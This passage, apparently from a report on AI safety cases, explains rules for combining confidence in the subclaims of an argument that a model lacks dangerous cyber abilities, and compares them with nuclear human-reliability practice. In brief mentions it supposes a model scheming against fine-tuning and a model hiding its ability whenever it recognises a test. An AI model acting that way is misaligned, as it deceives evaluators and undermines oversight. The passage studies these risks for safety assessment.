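Barrett and colleagues used one set of invented numbers and did not ask anyone to assess the merged versions. Their trial therefore cannot show how much real assessors' totals would change or which version would be most accurate.

### Comparing doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby have long been cautious about the absolute numbers. In the abstract of *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They recommend using the probabilities mainly for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues came to agree.

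As an example, Barrett and colleagues compared the benefits of settling two doubts. If the developer could show that attacks would not stay hidden for weeks, confidence in detection might rise from 60% to 85%, raising total confidence from 17% to 25%. Settling the doubt about shutdowns under pressure might raise confidence in that component from 80% to 90%, but total confidence only to 20%.

Comparisons like this depend less on how the argument is divided than the totals do. Under the product method, settling the doubt about detection multiplies the total by 0.85/0.6, an increase of 42%, regardless of what the other components are or how finely the assessor divides them. Summing the doubts ranks the two in the same order, but only if the assessor keeps negative totals. If those are rounded up to zero, the total is zero before and after either improvement.

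Barrett and colleagues' formula for deciding which doubt to investigate first loses some of this advantage. It adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the number of points refuting it would add to the total, then divides by the effort required. With the probability and the gain weighted equally, the detection doubt scores 1.38 and the shutdown doubt 0.85. The gains in confidence, 0.08 and 0.03, hardly affect these scores because the probabilities, 0.75 and 0.65, are much larger. In a full safety case with a total near zero, the gains would be even smaller, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on probability and effort. Using the percentage increase in the total would avoid this.

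### A panel of language models

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities of the argument's lowest-level claims. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which a group of experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed little between rounds.

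They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, whose final predictions could use more than six months of extra news. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

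A forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. If 40% of the questions resolved as yes, a panel that answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The test is some evidence that the panel's probabilities were reasonable for news events, but it doesn't establish that the panel forecast better than people.

The researchers then asked the panel how likely it was that eight doubts about the cyber template were justified.

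| Doubt | Panel's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
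| The model schemes to get around fine-tuning | 19% |

When the researchers ran the panel ten times, each estimate typically varied by only four to seven points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, which was one of their aims, but the estimates could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model share the same training and can repeat the same mistake. The researchers could judge the panel on the Metaculus questions because those had definite answers. To check a doubt such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" in the same way, someone would first have to decide what would make it true.

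The panel considered each doubt separately, so its answers don't show how the doubts are related. If the doubts were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about 0.03%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as high as 27%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts, so neither figure is an estimate of how likely a finished case would be to hold.

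They proposed the panel for estimates like the seven numbers in the fragment, but did not use it for them. It might do this badly. On the Metaculus questions, it gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, and averaging 50 varied answers makes extreme figures harder to reach. If 45 members said 100% and five said 50%, their equally weighted average would be 95%. Seven components at 95% multiply to 70%, so a panel like this could reject a strong argument even if nearly all its members were certain of every part.

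## Rules for combining confidence in safety engineering

The two rules in the cyber trial came from Bloomfield and Rushby, who stopped recommending them for general use in December 2025. They explain that under both rules confidence shrinks at each level of an argument, so the top claim always gets a very low figure. What the argument is about also has little effect on either rule's result. For example, three tests of a single claim get the same total as three separate requirements if the confidences match.

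They blame this on using one calculation for two purposes. A reviewer checking an argument's logic requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its role. But the role matters when calculating confidence, because extra evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it and an extra requirement should lower it. So they now check the logic first, including a search for objections, and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. At each step, they choose a rule that fits how the subclaims are related.

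### Four relations between subclaims

The product of doubts rule combines subclaims that offer different evidence for the same conclusion. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a program must contain no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong only 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.10), so confidence rises to 99.5%.

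In other arguments, the subclaims deal with separate circumstances. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the rule is a weighted average:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

Subclaims may also be related by containment, where one removes only doubts that another already removes. The first then adds nothing, and the confidence is that of the stronger subclaim. They see little use for this rule except as a cautious estimate when nobody can show that two kinds of evidence are independent. Finally, the chain rule applies when each subclaim builds on the ones before it and the conclusion needs them all.

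The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's side-claim. In the software example, 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough lowers 99.5% to just under 90%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, although extra evidence in a claim's favour should not make it less likely. The multiplication counts the confidence as zero if the methods are too similar, even though the testing would still support the claim. Using the 95% from testing in that case gives a total of 99%.

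Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Rule | When it applies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of doubts | All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 0.55 |
| Product | All are needed and independent | 0.612 |
| Chain rule | All are needed, and the later two have conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Simple average | Separate circumstances with equal risk | 0.85 |
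| Weighted average | Separate circumstances with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | 0.865 |
| Highest figure | One subclaim covers everything the others do | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | Independent evidence for the same claim | 0.997 |

Choosing the wrong row can greatly change the estimated risk. One suggested method averages the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighting the first by confidence in the argument and the second by doubt. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm in a year if its safety argument is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 2.3% with a confidence of 0.55 and 0.11% with a confidence of 0.997, a twentyfold difference.

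### The seven-day response again

Bloomfield and Rushby applied their new scheme to the fragment from Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer detects a new kind of attack, revises the safety case and takes the model offline. Confidence in the three stages, including their side-claims, was 48%, 81% and 56%. Each stage depends on the one before, so neither averaging nor the product of doubts is suitable.

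They use the chain rule and argue that the numbers were already conditional. The revision subclaim allows five days from detection, and the removal subclaim allows one day from the moment the top claim becomes false. On this reading, the product method was exact all along:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218

The result is higher than the original 17.4% only because it leaves out the remaining side-claim, that the stages follow each other without delay, which had 80% confidence. The reanalysis's own method would include this side-claim, which would bring the total back to 17.4%, now with a better justification.

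Even that reason depends on what the assessor had in mind. The chain rule requires the assessor to suppose that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day, but "within five days of detection" only specifies when the five days start. A developer that good at monitoring is probably well organised, and so more likely to revise the safety case on time. If the assessor therefore raised 81% to 90% and 56% to 70%, the product would be 30% instead of 22%. Barrett and colleagues listed independence as an assumption, which suggests that they made no such adjustment, and people find it hard to make one even when asked.

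### Ten subclaims in place of one

Averaging avoids the steady fall in confidence, but its result can still depend on how the claim is divided. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that nine gave implausible results. Three of the methods gave substantially different answers depending on how finely the analyst divided the hazards, even though the system and the evidence stayed the same.

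Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple version of this criticism. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average of all 11 rises to 90.9%.

They call the example contrived. They argue that a good partition follows natural divisions and that smaller pieces would warrant less confidence. For instance, if someone divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part provides less evidence than the whole. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten pieces would have to fall to about 75%.

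This reply works when the ten pieces are smaller amounts of evidence for the same claim, but not when each piece is a smaller claim. An assessor who is 95% confident that a developer has dealt with all ten hazards must be at least 95% confident about each one, so the simple average would be 90.9% or higher.

Their weighted formula provides a better answer. The stronger subclaim originally carried half the weight, so its ten replacements should share that half, at 5% each:

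10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.725

With the weights fixed in this way, the number of subclaims does not affect the average. Graydon and Holloway noted that every paper that weighted hazards used equal weights, and that none explained how to choose them. Someone still has to estimate how much of the risk each subclaim covers, and the average is sensitive to that estimate. If a developer argued that the weak subclaim covered only 20% of the risk, the average would rise from 72.5% to 86%.

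An average can also hide a serious weakness. In one of their examples, a system had 21 hazards and a score of about 80%. When they changed the evidence on one hazard to point strongly towards danger, the score fell only to 77%. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one and reported that the score fell to 8%. That figure is too low, and matches what they would get by still dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives 55%, which is still a large drop when neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

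Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their check of the logic would reject an argument with such a weak subclaim before anyone calculated an average. That deals with extreme cases, but they don't say how much confidence a subclaim needs to pass. In the cyber fragment, they went ahead with a subclaim at 48% confidence.

### What a weighted average measures

Suppose a safety claim has two subclaims, that a model gives no dangerous help with conventional attacks (95%) and that it gives none with novel ones (50%). The average, 72.5%, cannot be the probability that both are true, because out of 100 such models, at most 50 would be safe in both respects. The average is too high because it counts every model that is safe in only one respect as half safe.

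A weighted average is the right probability when exactly one of the circumstances will apply and the assessor does not know which. For example, a developer might plan to sell a model to one customer, equally likely to be a hospital or a bank. If the model is 95% likely to be safe in a hospital and 50% likely to be safe in a bank, it is 72.5% likely to be safe for its customer. If both buy it, both subclaims must be true for the model to be safe for its customers, so the probability is at most 50%. A publicly released model is like the second case, since people may try every kind of attack.

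Bloomfield and Rushby state all their rules in terms of how much concern the subclaims remove. They write that removing a given percentage of doubt adds the same percentage of confidence. This is true only if the percentages are shares of the whole range of possibilities. Suppose an assessor is already 70% confident that a model is safe because similar models were harmless, and new evidence removes 90% of the remaining doubt. Three percentage points of doubt are left, so confidence is 97%. An assessor who started with no confidence would end at 90% after removing the same share. The share of concern removed therefore differs from the probability that the claim is true.

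The weighted average is still useful for planning. If the weights represent expected harm, it estimates how much of that harm the developer has dealt with and shows where further work would help most. A developer could reasonably report 72.5% as progress in reducing risk, as long as nobody reads it as confidence that the model is safe.

### Adding another subclaim

Making an argument longer affects confidence very differently depending on the rule. In the table, each subclaim has a confidence of 90%, except under the chain rule, where only the first does and each later subclaim has a 99% chance of being true if the earlier ones are.

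| Rule | One subclaim | Two | Five | Ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of doubts | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Product | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| Chain rule | 90% | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| Average, or highest figure | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Product of doubts | 90% | 99% | 99.999% | Almost 100% |

Under the chain rule, adding a requirement lowers confidence only to the extent that the requirement would still be in doubt if the earlier subclaims were true. Splitting an existing requirement does not change confidence.

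Developers can raise the combined confidence by leaving out requirements under the product method, by adding subclaims that are easy to establish under a simple average, and by collecting weak evidence under the product of doubts. With the product of doubts, ten independent reasons that each justify only 30% confidence give a combined confidence of 97%.

Ten independent reasons would be hard to find in an AI evaluation. Take two tests that would each reveal a dangerous ability 90% of the time. Under the product of doubts, the chance that at least one reveals it is 99%. But suppose half of each test's failures come from a flaw that affects both, such as the model hiding its ability whenever it recognises a test. That flaw is present 5% of the time, so the chance is slightly under 95%, and adding more tests with the same flaw could never raise it above 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying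 several assumptions about dependence when its extent is unknown, and investigating further if the choice matters.

Under the new rules, having many subclaims at one level no longer lowers confidence, but having many levels still does. The cyber template has five divisions between the top claim and the test results, each with a side-claim. If every side-claim has 95% confidence, multiplying all five together limits confidence in the top claim to 77%, even with perfect confidence in every test result.

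### Rules for an inability argument

Different parts of the cyber template need different rules.

| Part of the argument | How the subclaims are related | Suitable rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional and novel attacks | The model must be safe from both | Chain rule |
| Different attackers and targets | The model must be safe in every important case | Chain rule |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Lacking either ability may stop an attack that needs both | Product of doubts, adjusted for shared causes |
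| Automated runs and trials with human users | Either might reveal the model's ability | Product of doubts, adjusted for shared causes |
| Side-claims about the quality of the tests | The test results prove little without them | Chain rule, plus the chance that the model is harmless anyway |

The main structure consists of requirements, so a developer can't avoid the chain rule by switching to an average.

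The right rule for combining confidence can depend on the attacker. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model cannot find serious software flaws and 80% confident that it cannot exploit them. An attacker who relies on the model for both tasks fails if either claim is true, which has a probability of 96% if the claims are independent. But both claims probably share a cause, such as the model's general weakness at programming, so the probability could be as low as 80%. If the attacker already knows how to exploit flaws, only the first claim matters, and the probability is 80% whether or not the claims are independent.

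### Networks for dependent subclaims

When subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network instead of a simple formula. In their software-testing example, the argument that the software is correct relies on the specification being correct (99%), the test oracle being correct (92%) and the software having passed its tests (97%). They average these figures and report 96% confidence in the conclusion.

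By their own account, an average is for separate circumstances, but this argument needs all three of these things to be true together. If they are independent, the probability of that is 88%. This isn't the probability that the software is correct either, since the software can be correct even if the oracle is faulty.

The network estimates the correctness of the software directly, using slightly different inputs. Before any tests, it gives the software a 98.5% chance of being correct. Passing the tests raises this to 99.8% on the paper's printed inputs, although the paper reports 99.5%. Even after the tests, the average and the product both give less confidence than the network gives before them. Most of the network's confidence comes from its starting assumption that developers usually write correct software, which the other two calculations leave out.

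A reviewer can challenge that assumption because the network makes it explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their numbers were "plucked from the air" and that the exercise is valuable for seeing how the results change with the inputs. An inability argument would start from a similar assumption about how likely a new model is to have the dangerous ability. The evidence for that assumption would be much weaker for the most capable model yet than for a small copy of an old one.

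Somebody who understands the system has to draw the network, because an argument's diagram does not show which subclaims share a cause. Graydon and Holloway tested a method that used one standard network for every step of an argument. When they lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to almost nothing, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%. Multiplying by the confidence in this side-claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, would have reduced confidence in safety almost to zero. A network with the wrong connections can therefore be worse than simple multiplication.

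### Limits on multiplied human errors

Nuclear engineers have long worried that multiplying probabilities can make a system look too safe. They estimate the chance of an accident by listing the equipment failures and human errors that would have to happen together. If an accident requires operators to fail at four separate actions, and each failure has a probability of 10%, multiplying gives 1 in 10,000. But a crew that misreads one instrument might get all four actions wrong, so the true probability could be much higher.

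The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (NUREG-1792; Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005) advises analysts to look for links between errors, such as the same crew, the same warning signals or little time between actions. After one failure, the next is three to ten times as likely if the dependence is low to moderate, and has a probability between 10% and 50% if it is high. If four actions each have a 1 in 10 chance of failure, treating them as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four fail. Using 50% for the last three raises that to 1 in 80.

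The guidance also sets a lower limit of about 1 in 100,000 on the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence, unless the analyst can justify a smaller figure. The limit is there because analysts can't rule out shared causes they have not modelled, such as an operator having a heart attack. During a first rough screening, the limit is generally 5%, so that analysts do not discard an important sequence before checking it for dependence.

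A lower limit on the probability of human error can depend on how finely an analyst divides a task. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, pointed this out in *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010). One analyst might treat starting an emergency cooling system as a single action, while another might split it into recognising the need for cooling and carrying out the procedure. EPRI advised setting one limit for the whole function, however the analyst divides it. It proposed 1 in 100,000 for combinations of errors with low dependence, 1 in a million for very low dependence, and no limit for errors that the analyst can show are independent. Of the six utilities that answered its survey, some used no limit for combined errors and others used limits between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2 million.

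Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) explain in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that applying a minimum probability to each accident sequence can also make the total too high. Suppose two sequences start from the same event and differ in only one operator action. If the analyst gives each the minimum of 1 in 100,000, the total is 2 in 100,000. But if the minimum represents the chance of a heart attack, one heart attack would cause both sequences, and the total should still be 1 in 100,000. With 100 such sequences, the total would be 100 times too high. They add that the NRC may have meant the minimum as a prompt to check for missed dependence, but that analysts have often treated it as absolute.

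EPRI's newer method deals with the double counting by including shared causes in the model. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts group the actions that one cause could defeat, then add that cause as a single event that makes them all fail. One such cause is a crew concentrating on the wrong problem. If nothing else links the actions, the method gives this a probability of 1 in 2,000 when the crew has less than an hour to recover and 1 in 20,000 when it has longer. The old lower limit remains as a separate event for causes that nobody has analysed. In April 2026, reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of how to identify the groups.

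These numbers rest largely on expert judgement about trained crews, so they can't be carried over to AI. But the idea of using a single event to represent shared causes can be applied wherever multiplication makes a model look safer, including when multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps or the doubts about several tests. It doesn't help with the requirements of an inability argument, where the usual complaint is that multiplication makes the model look less safe.

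Suppose three evaluations have a 10%, 15% and 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.3% of the time. A 2% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all miss it raises this to 2.3%, and splitting the evaluations into 30 smaller ones could never bring it below 2%. To check the 2% figure, a developer could count how often all three miss the ability in models trained to have hidden dangerous abilities. Even if at least one evaluation caught the ability every time, the developer would need to test 149 such models to be 95% confident that all three miss it less than 2% of the time.
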